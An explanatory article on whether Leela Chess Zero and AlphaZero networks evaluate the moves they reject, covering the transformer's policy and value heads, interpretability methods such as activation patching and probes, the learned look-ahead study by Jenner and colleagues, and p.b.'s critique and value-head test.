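# Do Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero networks evaluate the moves they reject?

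## How the network gives every legal move a number

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are chess programs that choose their moves with the help of a neural network: a large mathematical function whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) come from training and not from a programmer's knowledge of chess. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method and has since gone through several generations of networks. Given a chess position, such a network returns a probability for every legal move. The move with the highest probability is the network's choice. Every other legal move is a rejected move, and the most probable of the rejected moves is the runner-up. (A "move" here is one turn by one player, so White's 1st move comes before Black's 2nd and White's 3rd.)

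Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have found evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves to choose the current one, at least in difficult tactical positions. It is much less clear how the network treats the moves it rejects. It may compute what would follow from a bad move and give the move a low probability for that reason. Or it may give the move a low probability because of how the move looks, such as a knight going to the edge of the board, without computing any consequences.

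### The network and the tree search around it

In normal play the network is only half of the program. The other half is Monte Carlo tree search, an ordinary piece of code that calls the network over and over for each move of the game. The tree starts from the position on the board, each legal move leads from there to a new position, and the legal moves in that position lead further on. For each move in the tree, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains, the search stores the probability P that the network gave it, the number N of visits it has had, and Q, the average evaluation of the positions beyond it, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It then repeats these steps:

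1. From the root, follow the move with the highest Q + U, and go on doing so until the path reaches a position that the network has not evaluated.
2. Run the network once on that position. This gives probabilities for the moves there and an estimate of who is winning.
3. Carry the estimate back up the path and update N and Q, with a change of sign at each move, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

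The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

$$U = c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

N_total is the number of visits to the position where the move is available, and c sets how strongly the search explores. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network gives the three legal moves in a position 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. If c is 2 and the first 100 visits went 75 to the first move and 25 to the second, the bonuses are 0.19, 0.21 and 0.10. The third move has the smallest bonus even though it has had no visits. Leela also starts an unvisited move with a Q somewhat below that of the position it comes from, which delays it further. But if the search does visit the third move, it makes the move in the tree and runs the network on the resulting position, and from then on the move has its own evaluation.

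The program as a whole evaluates some of the moves it rejects, because its search tries them and stores their values where anyone can read them. But the search covers relatively few positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Much of AlphaZero's strength therefore has to come from the network itself.

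The studies switch the search off because programmers wrote its look-ahead by hand, so finding look-ahead there would reveal nothing new. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used the network without search to study algorithms that emerge within it during training. Even without search, Leela networks can play far better than most amateurs. The paper cites a bot on the chess site Lichess that played from a Leela network's move probabilities alone and reached ratings above 2600. The network they studied may be weaker. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran it as a Lichess bot, with some randomness in the first five moves of each side, and got ratings between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time control.

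### One pass through the transformer

The network that both groups studied is T82-768x15x24h, the strongest that the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. AlphaZero used an older design, the residual convolutional network (ResNet), as did Leela for a long time. Leela's first step away from that design was an output stage that uses attention, which Leela Chess Zero's *2022 progress* (2023) describes as the opening to transformers. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the move choice of BT4, a later transformer, is 270 Elo points stronger than that of the project's best convolutional network when neither uses search. A player with that advantage would be expected to score about 83% of the points.

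Leela's transformer represents each of the board's 64 squares as a vector, a list of numbers, much as a language model represents each token of text. The input for each square includes twelve yes-or-no entries for the piece on it (six piece types for each side), similar entries for the seven preceding positions, and some general facts such as castling rights. Another 64 entries mark the squares that some piece could reach from this one in a single move. A learned transformation turns these entries into a vector of 768 numbers for each square. The board is always shown from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn to play each colour separately.

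The 64 vectors then go through 15 layers, each with two steps. The first, attention, is the only step in which squares exchange information. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights. For example, the entry in row g6 and column h4 sets how much information flows from the vector on h4 to the vector on g6. Leela also has an unusual component called smolgen, which adjusts these weights using a calculation over the whole board. The second step, called feed-forward, transforms each square's vector separately. The layer adds the results to the existing vector, rescales it and passes it on. The intermediate numbers are called the network's activations, and the running vector on each square is called its residual stream.

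Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters in this network, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same model. Jenner's group also retrained the network slightly so that it no longer needed the preceding positions as input, because they wanted to alter positions freely and an altered position has no history. Sandmann's group mostly kept the original. Neither difference seems likely to matter much, since the retrained network plays as well as the original.

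One pass goes through the 15 layers once, without loops. The network has only those 15 layers to compute everything it computes about the position, including anything about the moves it chooses or rejects. But the heads within a layer work in parallel, so the architecture doesn't rule out work on several moves at the same time.

### From squares to probabilities

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into move probabilities. For each square, it computes a source vector that represents the square as a starting point and a target vector that represents it as a destination. A move's raw score, or logit, is the dot product of the starting square's source vector and the destination's target vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include developers of Leela's transformers, describes this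 as a form of attention between starting square and destination. Pawn promotions need some extra computation.

The real vectors have 768 entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a knight stands on f3, and the source vector of f3 is (2, 1). The target vectors of g5, e5 and h4 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The knight's move to g5 gets the logit 2·1 + 1·0 = 2, the move to e5 gets 1, and the move to h4 gets −3.

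The head computes such a number for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, most of which are not legal moves. With a target vector of (3, 0) for f4, the "move" from f3 to f4 would get a 6, the highest score so far, and no knight has ever made that move. The program therefore masks the table: it sets the logit of every illegal move to minus infinity. A softmax turns the remaining logits z into probabilities:

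$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the three knight moves are the only legal ones, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which sum to 10.16. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%.

The network's design gives every legal move a score, and before masking it gives every illegal move one too. A score for the knight's move to h4 is therefore no evidence that the network examined that move. The −3 might mean that the network found that Black can trap the knight there, or it might equally come from a general tendency to score knight moves to the edge low. Nobody can tell from the score alone what produced it.

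A move's logit depends on the final vectors of just two squares, so anything the network has computed about the consequences of the knight's move to h4 can only affect that move's logit if it has reached f3 or h4 by the last layer. Moves also share these vectors, so there is no separate place for each move where a researcher could check for an evaluation. All three knight moves use the same source vector, and a bishop that could go to g5 would use the same target vector as the knight's move to that square.

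Softmax compares the moves only in a limited sense. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so raising one move's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. This calculation comes at the very end of the pass and works the same way on any set of scores, however the network produced them, so it is not evidence that the network has followed two lines of play and weighed one against the other.

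Most of the experiments report their effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the three moves the log odds are 0.98, −1.01 and −5.31. The advantage over plain percentages is that the scale doesn't squash small probabilities. A fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, and it takes a move from 5% to 1.2%; the second change looks trivial in percentage points, but both cut the odds by the same factor of about 4.5. For rejected moves, which tend to live at the bottom of the scale, this matters a lot. There is a catch, however. In terms of logits,

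$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = z_i - \log\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}$$

and the second term contains all the rival moves. If the logit for g5 rises from 2 to 3, the move to e5 drops from 26.8% to 11.9%, and its log odds fall by 1.0, although its own logit is still 1. An experiment that lowers the log odds of a rejected move may have damaged something about that move, or it may have made a rival better. To tell these apart, one has to look at the logits as well.

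### The value head and the position it values

The network has a second main output, the value head, which takes the same final vectors as the policy head because the two share the whole body of the network. The value head compresses the vector on each square to 32 numbers, joins these into one list of 2,048, and reduces the list to the probabilities that the player to move wins, draws or loses. AlphaZero's value head gives a single number instead.

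These three probabilities describe the input position as a whole, not any particular move. If one move forces mate and the other thirty lose, the right output is a near-certain win, which does not reflect the thirty losing moves. To get a value for the knight's move to h4, one has to make the move, run the network again on the new position, and swap the win and loss probabilities, because the opponent is now the player to move.

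The Leela engine offers both ways of playing without a deeper search. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, the "policyhead" setting evaluates one position and plays the most probable move, while "valuehead" evaluates every position one move ahead and plays the move with the best value. Monroe and colleagues compared both on a 191-million-parameter relative of the network above. The policy strategy rated 2374 Elo and solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. The value strategy rated 2466 and solved 97.2%, but took about twenty times the computation, assuming their estimate of twenty legal moves in an average position. A single pass therefore provides most of the strength, but valuing each move separately adds something that the policy head's numbers lack. The single pass may still contain evaluations of rejected moves, but if so, the policy head gets less out of them than twenty separate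 passes do.

### Tools for looking behind the score

To find out what a pass computes, researchers have to look inside it, using a handful of techniques borrowed from work on language models. One puzzle from Jenner and colleagues illustrates several of them. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving mate. This best sequence for both sides is the puzzle's principal variation. The target square of the first move is g6, and that of the third is h4.

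Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a particular activation. The experimenter makes a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change. In this puzzle the change is on h6, on the same file as the mating rook. The experimenter runs the network on both positions, then runs it on the original again with one activation, say the vector on h4 after layer 10, replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the log odds of the knight move drop, the choice depends on something in that vector.

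The result depends on how the corrupted position is chosen. If an enemy pawn simply attacked g6, the knight move would fail for a reason any beginner can spot, and patching would pick up shallow pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred candidates per position (add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move a piece to an empty square) and filtered them with the help of a tiny Leela network of 390,000 parameters. They kept only changes that lowered the best move's probability below 10% in the large network while reducing its log odds by no more than 0.2 in the tiny one. They also removed changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these tend to work by making some other move extremely good. From the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the tiny network's probabilities least.

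A large effect proves that the output depends on something at that spot that differs between the two positions, but not what that something is. The vector on h4 might encode "the rook mates here" or just "this file is open". A small effect proves even less, because other squares may hold the same information. Rejected moves are harder to test because the filters select changes that ruin the best move. If the change on h6 leaves the runner-up and its continuation (the moves that would follow it) unchanged, the information about that continuation will be much the same in both runs. Patching it across will then have little or no effect, even if the network relies on it heavily. Testing a rejected move therefore requires a corruption that affects that move.

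Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter sets a component to zero and measures how the output changes. The component can be a whole attention head or a single entry in one of its tables, such as the weight with which g6 takes in information from h4. With 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 4,096 entries per head, that entry is one of about 1.5 million. If ablating it lowered the log odds of the knight move, that would show that this route from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square contributes to the choice. But the component may never be zero in normal operation, in which case some of the drop comes from the abnormal value rather than the lost information. Experimenters usually control for this by ablating other entries, or the same kind of entry on a random square, and checking whether the log odds fall as much. If an ablation has no effect, the information may still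 be reaching the same square by another route.

A probe doesn't interfere with the network at all. It is a small classifier that learns to read some fact from the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the target square of the 3rd move. It receives the vector h on the 1st move's target square t₁ and compares it with the vector on each square y:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

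The probe learns the matrices U and V from 70% of the puzzles and is tested on the other 30%. In the example, it receives the vector on g6 and should output h4. Some of the probe's accuracy could come from its own training rather than from what Leela has learned. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters and no chess training. That probe was right 15% of the time, compared with 92% on the trained network. Guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so a probe can beat chance even on an untrained network, and 15% is the fairer baseline.

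A probe cannot prove that the network uses the information the probe decodes. For example, castling rights are part of the input on every square, so a probe could presumably recover them from the early layers even in a position with a mate in one, where they make no difference to the right move. Similarly, a probe that found the continuation of a rejected move would show that the activations contain it (or contain enough to derive it), but the move's low score might still have some other cause. Jenner and colleagues also distinguish between information that can be decoded and information that influences the output, which is why they use patching and ablation as well as a probe.

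The logit lens shows which move the network would play if it stopped early. It applies the policy head to the vectors after, say, layer 10. In the knight example, the lens might give the move to e5 60% after that layer, against 26.8% in the final output, and one would conclude that the last layers made the network less likely to play it. Applying the lens to Leela takes some care because each layer rescales the residual stream after adding to it. Sandmann and colleagues passed the vectors through the remaining layers with all attention and feed-forward outputs set to zero. They kept the learned scale factors of the rescaling steps but dropped the constants that those steps normally add. Dropping the constants hardly affects the results, since keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

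The lens is the only one of these tools that ranks all the legal moves at every depth, which makes it attractive for a question about rejected moves. But the policy head was trained to read only final vectors, so it may misread information about a move in an earlier layer. A low score on the lens at layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that layer 10 holds nothing about the move. Other researchers try to get round this by training a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output. Sandmann and colleagues had good reason to decide against this, because such a translator learns to hide exactly the cases in which an earlier layer favours a move that the network ends up rejecting. A high score on the untrained lens is more informative than a low one, because it shows that the vectors at that depth already favour the move. It doesn't show why they favour it. The network may have calculated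 a mate, or it may just tend to favour checks.

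## Look-ahead along the move the network plays

The dispute about rejected moves started with an experiment on the moves the network plays. Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network chooses its moves purely by heuristics, such as giving a high probability to any move that looks like a knight fork, or also uses look-ahead, meaning that information about future moves helps determine the current one. They concluded that it uses look-ahead in at least some difficult positions. They did not study the moves it rejects, but later work on those moves has borrowed their network, puzzles and methods, so it matters what their design could detect.

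### Puzzles that a weak network fails

The study started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between humans. In each puzzle, the player to move has an advantage that only one move keeps, and the principal variation is at least three moves long.

The team's first attempts on ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, as Jenner recalls in the post with which Jenner and colleagues announced the paper. He suspected that pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles. The team therefore used the tiny Leela network as a gauge of what is obvious, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

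- The tiny network gives no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- The large network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there is one expected reply and therefore one 3rd move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. The puzzle with the knight move to g6 is one of them.

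According to the paper, the researchers set these thresholds by looking at puzzles by hand and did not tune them on any interpretability result. However, they added the weak network because early results were poor, and it immediately made the results cleaner. This doesn't undermine the claim that look-ahead exists somewhere in the network, but it means the effect sizes below don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in such positions.

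### From h6 to h4 to g6

For activation patching, the researchers used activations from the corrupted positions described earlier, each with one subtle change. They had also tried activations from a random other puzzle, but then many parts of the network seemed to matter, so the method didn't locate anything.

They patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In the example, the inputs differ only on h6. The square that matters is h6 in the early layers, h4 (where the rook will give mate two moves later) in the middle layers, and g6 (where the knight lands) in the late layers. The architecture explains h6 and g6, because any later difference has to start on h6 and the policy head computes the knight move's logit partly from the vector on g6. But nothing in the architecture gives h4 a special role in choosing a knight move.

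The averages over all the puzzles follow the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move cuts the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. A move that started at 90% would fall only to 58%, so the network would still play it. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the other 61 squares, leaving out the corrupted square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Those maxima average 0.55 in layer 10, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding baseline because it uses the most influential of the 61 squares in every puzzle, yet the 3rd move's target square, which is chosen in advance, has a much larger average effect. If that square mattered only because tactically busy squares matter in general, some other busy square should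 often have had as large an effect.

The target square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, shows no comparable effect, even in the puzzles where it differs from that of the 1st. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's 1st move any worse. On the second suggestion, suppressing the reply should not hurt a good move, because a good move works even against the best reply. But a rejected move that is bad usually fails because of that reply, so if the network has computed the reply, suppressing it should make the move look better. The experiment could not show this because it measured only the log odds of the best move.

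For both the 1st and 3rd moves, the square a piece leaves also matters much less than the square where it lands. The researchers have no firm explanation for this either.

### The head that links the two squares

If information on h4 influences a knight move to g6, some attention head has to carry it there. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Vasil Georgiev, a co-author, had noticed this head first and guessed what it does.

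In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", since the rook reaches h4 after the knight reaches g6. The head's depth in the network is consistent with this, because the 3rd move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's square matters most after layer 12.

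The researchers then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. This is hard to explain unless the route from h4 to g6 carries information that the choice of move depends on. In most puzzles, however, the fall was smaller than 1.5. The network may use other routes in those puzzles, or it may not need the information.

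### What the rook would do on h4

L12H12 carries information back from the 3rd move to the 1st. Look-ahead would presumably also involve working out what the 3rd move achieves. For this, Jenner and colleagues point to "piece-movement heads", whose attention follows how a particular piece moves. In a rook head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with squares a rook could reach from it. The researchers found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. There seem to be at most a handful of queen heads, and the network may handle queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

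The hypothesis is that if a rook will land on h4, the rook heads help to determine what it would attack from there. Applied to the example, the test would set to zero, in all 29 rook heads, every weight by which another square takes in information from h4, except the weight for d4, where the rook stands now. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 and would lose only the move's consequences. The example was not part of the test because its principal variation ends with the mate on h4, and the researchers used only puzzles that continue after the 3rd move.

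In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. That is far more often than with L12H12, but the intervention is also far larger, at roughly 1,400 to 1,800 weights depending on the piece, so the controls are important. The same intervention had little effect when applied to a random square or to the heads for other piece types, such as the bishop heads when a rook will land on the square. According to the paper, the heads for the piece that will land there probably also do a lot of simpler work, such as tracking which pieces attack what in the current position, so some of the damage may not come from lost look-ahead.

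The same heads could in principle work for rejected moves too, since a rook head's table also covers squares where a rook would land after a move the network rejects. The ablation doesn't show whether the network uses the heads this way, because it covered only the best line and random squares.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

Patching and ablation cannot identify what information the vector on h4 contains, so Jenner and colleagues also used the probe described earlier, which predicts the 3rd move's target square. They modeled it on L12H12, which also compares the vectors on two squares, but trained the probe's matrices from scratch, separately for each layer. Accuracy mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. A second probe predicts the square the 3rd move starts from.

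The probe can reach 92% accuracy only because of the filters. In an ordinary position the opponent has several sensible replies, each with its own best answer, so there is no single 3rd move to predict. Even in these puzzles, the probe alone would be weak evidence. Jenner told Daniel Filan in *38.3*, a December 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that with only the probe he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about mechanisms. In his view, the probe is plainly about future moves but only correlational, while the interventions are causal but need some interpretation before they count as look-ahead.

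Attempts to combine the probe with interventions on the activations have not worked so far. The obvious experiment is to remove the direction in the activations that the probe associates with a future move. Jenner told Filan that this often ruins the network's play, but that other changes of similar size do too. Jenner also wanted to add a vector derived from the probe and see the network switch to a specific different move, but he had no such results. That would be better evidence about rejected moves than any fall in the log odds of the best move, because it would show the network switching to an alternative for a predictable reason.

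The patching and ablation results also hold for the value head, which is unsurprising because it shares the network's body with the policy head. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measuring the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move. Intervening on L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49. The only new finding was that another attention head, L14H3, seems very important to the value head alone. In these puzzles the win depends on one move, so the value estimate ought to depend on that move's continuation. These results don't show that the network has an estimate for any other move.

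### Sacrifices and other puzzles

In the example, the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, so the first and second moves have the same target square. This happens in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The player often sacrifices a piece, and the tiny network seems especially bad at finding such moves.

The results are noticeably weaker in the other 17% of puzzles, about 3,800, though most of the effects keep their general pattern. The exception is L12H12. Zeroing its weight from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's has less effect in these puzzles than zeroing its other 4,095 weights, whereas in the sacrifice puzzles it has more. Jenner and colleagues also tried zeroing the weight from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd move's, in case the information took that route, and the effect was smaller still. They suggest that L12H12 may do a different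 and less important job in these positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the same puzzles into finer groups by which of the three moves share a target square, and extended the analysis to the 5th and 7th moves. Head L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a target square and the 3rd move goes to a different one. Patching any single head has no strong effect when neither the opponent's reply nor the 3rd move lands on the 1st move's target square.

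The clearest mechanism in this work therefore applies to sacrifices. Some rejected moves resemble sacrifices, since many blunders put a piece where the opponent can take it. Many others are quiet moves to which the opponent replies elsewhere on the board. It is unclear which route the information takes for quiet moves, even when they are the best moves.

### What the design leaves out

The dataset includes only puzzles in which the large network gave every correct move at least 50%, so it contains none in which the network rejected the right move. The stated reason for this changed between versions of the paper. In the June 2024 preprint, Jenner and colleagues argue that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line. In the NeurIPS version, they grant that Leela may then be representing an incorrect continuation, and may fail for that very reason, but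 they point out that there are many incorrect lines and only one correct one, so researchers wouldn't know which to look for. That is a sensible reason to leave out failed puzzles, but it applies just as much to the rejected moves in the puzzles that stayed in. Lichess annotates only the best line, so anyone who wants to find the continuation of a rejected move first has to decide what that continuation is.

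The dataset also excludes close decisions. Each puzzle has a single winning move, and the runner-up can have at most half of the probability. If the network ever compares the results of two lines, the comparison would probably matter most when both lines are good.

The puzzle set does contain rejected moves that look attractive. In each of the 22,500 puzzles, the tiny network gives the best move a probability of at most 10%, so it gives at least 90% to moves that the large network rejects. Something in the large network's additional computation leads it away from those moves. It might compute that they fail. Or it might compute only that the knight move mates, which raises that move's logit, and softmax then lowers the probability of every other move without any calculation about them. Both accounts predict that patching h4 will hurt the knight move, and it did.

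The measure makes rejected moves even harder to detect. The target squares of rival moves and their continuations count among the 61 "other squares" unless they coincide with one of the three special ones. Suppose the runner-up is a queen move that prepares a later check on f7, and the network stores that fact on f7. If patching f7 weakens the queen move, the log odds of the knight move rise, but the baseline records only the largest fall. If the patch strengthens the queen move instead, the log odds of the knight move fall, but that effect would be absorbed into the average of 0.55, with nothing to connect it to the queen move. Similarly, the 4,095 weights of L12H12 used as a control include any that link a rival move to its own continuation.

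The probe starts from the target square of the move the network has chosen. For example, given that the player moves to g6, it predicts where the 3rd move goes. All its training examples involve correct moves. It could be given the target square of a rejected move, but its prediction couldn't be checked without an annotated continuation.

None of this contradicts what Jenner and colleagues claim. They list among their limitations that they looked at a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they say one might call search. They also made their description of the main result slightly more cautious, changing "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint to "clear evidence" in the conference version.

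### Jenner's later comments

Filan asked Jenner what the look-ahead algorithm might be, and Jenner described two possibilities that the experiments don't distinguish. The network might start from a desirable future move, such as a mate on h4, and work back to a move that prepares it. Or it might go through the moves it could make now, work out good follow-ups for each and evaluate the moves on that basis. If the network works back from the mate, it can give a low number to a move that prepares nothing without examining what would follow that move. If it works forward from each candidate, it has examined what would follow at least some of the rejected moves and found those moves worse.

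In his part of the announcement by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner described a third possibility, in which the network considers one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falls back on some "safe" alternative by heuristic. The network would then have computed the consequences of the move it rejected but not those of the move it played. Jenner offered this as a case of look-ahead that is arguably not search, but he "strongly" suspected that Leela does sometimes compare several lines. He based this on anecdotal evidence that the team had found hard to turn into systematic experiments.

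Jenner described some of that evidence to Filan, including a few puzzles in which two different first moves start mating sequences that end in much the same position. When the team intervened on one of the two moves, the network's evaluation stayed high, consistent with a winning position. When they intervened on both, the evaluation dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner interpreted this as a logical "or", or a maximum, over the two lines, since either is enough to win.

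The network can play only one of the two moves, so it rejects the other, and on this reading the rejected move's continuation contributes to the evaluation of the position. This would be direct evidence that the network computes something about a line it doesn't play. But the test covered only a few puzzles, and Jenner described it as something the team "tried once". The team left it out of the paper's appendices because finding many such puzzles automatically is difficult. Both moves also won, so even a well-supported result would cover only good alternatives, while most moves a network rejects are bad. And since the two lines ended so similarly, the network might represent a single mating pattern that either move can reach, rather than evaluate each line separately.

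Jenner also acknowledged that the published effects are uneven. When an intervention has an effect, it is often large, with a move's probability frequently falling from 50% or 60% to around 10%. But some puzzles show no effect, even after all the filtering. The team examined a number of these by hand and found the lack of effect reasonable, though Jenner conceded that this should perhaps not convince anyone else. He guessed that some look-ahead happens in every position, because networks probably have trouble switching a circuit off completely, and that it often makes no difference because heuristics have already determined the move. If so, an ablation that has no effect is poor evidence that the network has computed nothing, and this would apply to rejected moves as well.

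Critics of the paper accept most of the measurements but dispute the word "look-ahead", because a network that had only learned many multi-move patterns would also need to represent whether the rook can reach h4. In a later exchange, Jenner wrote that he expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns rather than implement crisp algorithms.

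## Three views of what happens to rejected moves

"The network evaluates the moves it rejects" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for another. In the earlier example, the knight's move to h4 got a logit of −3 and a probability of 0.5%. Someone who holds that the network scores this move may be making any of four claims:

1. The move has a logit in the output.
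2. The network holds information about this particular move in this particular position, and the information affects the move's logit. It might register that the knight would stand undefended on h4.
3. The information includes the continuation, for instance that Black's queen then takes the knight and White can't win it back.
4. The network forms a value for the move, on the same scale as for other moves, and compares it with the values of rival moves before the output.

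The logit is there by design, so only the other three claims are in dispute, and they don't each depend on the one before. A network could give a move a value without representing any continuation, for example by subtracting an amount for each undefended piece. It could also represent the queen taking the knight and lower the logit directly, without computing a value.

Softmax doesn't make the last claim true. A logit reflects how strongly the network favours playing a move, not the move's value in this sense, so a move that loses a pawn and a move that loses the queen can both end up near zero probability. Evidence for a comparison would have to show that changing what the network represents about one move changes another move's logit, not only that move's log odds.

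### Look-ahead, search and pattern recognition

Jenner counts look-ahead as search only when the network compares the results of several lines. One LessWrong commenter doubted that a network would learn look-ahead without search, asking why it would follow a line except to compare it with others. But a single line can be useful by itself. If the rook mates on h4, the knight move to g6 wins regardless of what the other legal moves lead to.

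The best-known critic of the look-ahead result is p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, who objected in the comments under the announcement by Jenner and colleagues. In p.b.'s view, look-ahead and search are both a general procedure that uses move prediction and position evaluation as parts, making the predicted moves and assessing the resulting positions. p.b. suspects that Leela has instead learned what p.b. calls multi-move pattern recognition.

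In the case of the knight sacrifice on g6, for example, the network first learns that the move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It therefore also predicts the sacrifice in some positions where it fails. More training adds exceptions, such as when Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. The finished pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so erasing the information on h4 would damage the prediction, just as Jenner's group found. p.b. concludes that such experiments can't distinguish the two accounts even in principle, because any network that gets these positions right has to process that information. The accounts disagree about how the network gets it.

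The accounts do differ on unfamiliar positions. Suppose no piece ever blocked this rook mate in the training data. A pattern-recognising network might well have circuits that compute that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, but it would not have learned to count this against the knight sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would compute the position with the rook on h4, detect that the bishop can block on h6, and reject the sacrifice.

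Jenner answered that generality comes in degrees. A network could learn the blocking bishop for mates on h4 only, for rook mates anywhere on the h-file, for rook mates in general, or for attacks on a trapped queen as well as on the king. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads that do the same job in many positions. p.b. considered all of these pattern recognition, however broad the pattern, and contrasted them with human calculation, which is slow and deliberate and can make a player nearly certain about a combination they have never met. In a blitz game, p.b. would check the conditions and instantly play the sacrifice on g6, but wouldn't call that looking ahead.

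p.b. also proposed a thought experiment. Someone trains a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but removes one tactical motif from the mate examples while leaving it in the move examples. The network then knows which moves to play. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it has never met this one labelled as a mate and should miss it. Jenner expected a very narrow motif to carry over and was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He thought success more likely the more computation the two predictions share. That makes the experiment less decisive than it looks, because a network with two simple output heads on one body might succeed without stepping through any moves.

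Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for rejected moves. The claim about continuations requires only that the network contain information about them and that this information affect the move's logit. A network could meet that requirement by working through the moves or by having stored thousands of exceptions.

### Rejected moves without a strong pattern

p.b. wrote mainly about the moves Leela plays, but the account extends easily to the others. In its simplest form, a rejected move is one that fits no strong pattern. The knight's move to h4 gets −3 because the position has none of the features that made such moves good in training, and the network never needs to find out what would go wrong. This has some plausibility as an account of efficiency. Most legal moves in most positions are pointless, and refuting each of them would use up computation that a network with 15 layers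 could spend on the few serious ones.

p.b.'s own example allows for more than this, however. With a black bishop on d2, the sacrifice on g6 does fit a pattern, and an exception cancels it. The low number then reflects something specific, namely the bishop's retreat to h6, which would be the 4th move of the line. So the recognition view is compatible with the network holding facts about the continuation of an attractive bad move. It excludes a general procedure for working those facts out, and it has no need for a value that the network compares with others.

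### A test with the value head

In September 2024, p.b. published a test on LessWrong that compares Leela's two output heads. If the network picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, the value head should output a near-certain win. If it picks the move because the move looks promising, the value head may output only a moderate or low chance of winning.

For positions, p.b. used chess compositions, which are designed to be hard to guess and look unlike ordinary games, so a failure to generalise should be easier to see. The website of the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, supplied 193,704 problems. p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, almost any move wins for White and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore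 kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

Leela's top move was correct in slightly more than half of the problems, but the value head's estimates gave little sign that it had found a win. The average win probability was around 40% for the mates whose first move Leela got right, whether the mate was short or long, and around 30% for the mates it missed. In the full distributions, p.b. also found no big difference between solved and unsolved problems, which suggests that the 40% average doesn't hide a group of problems where the network was certain of a win.

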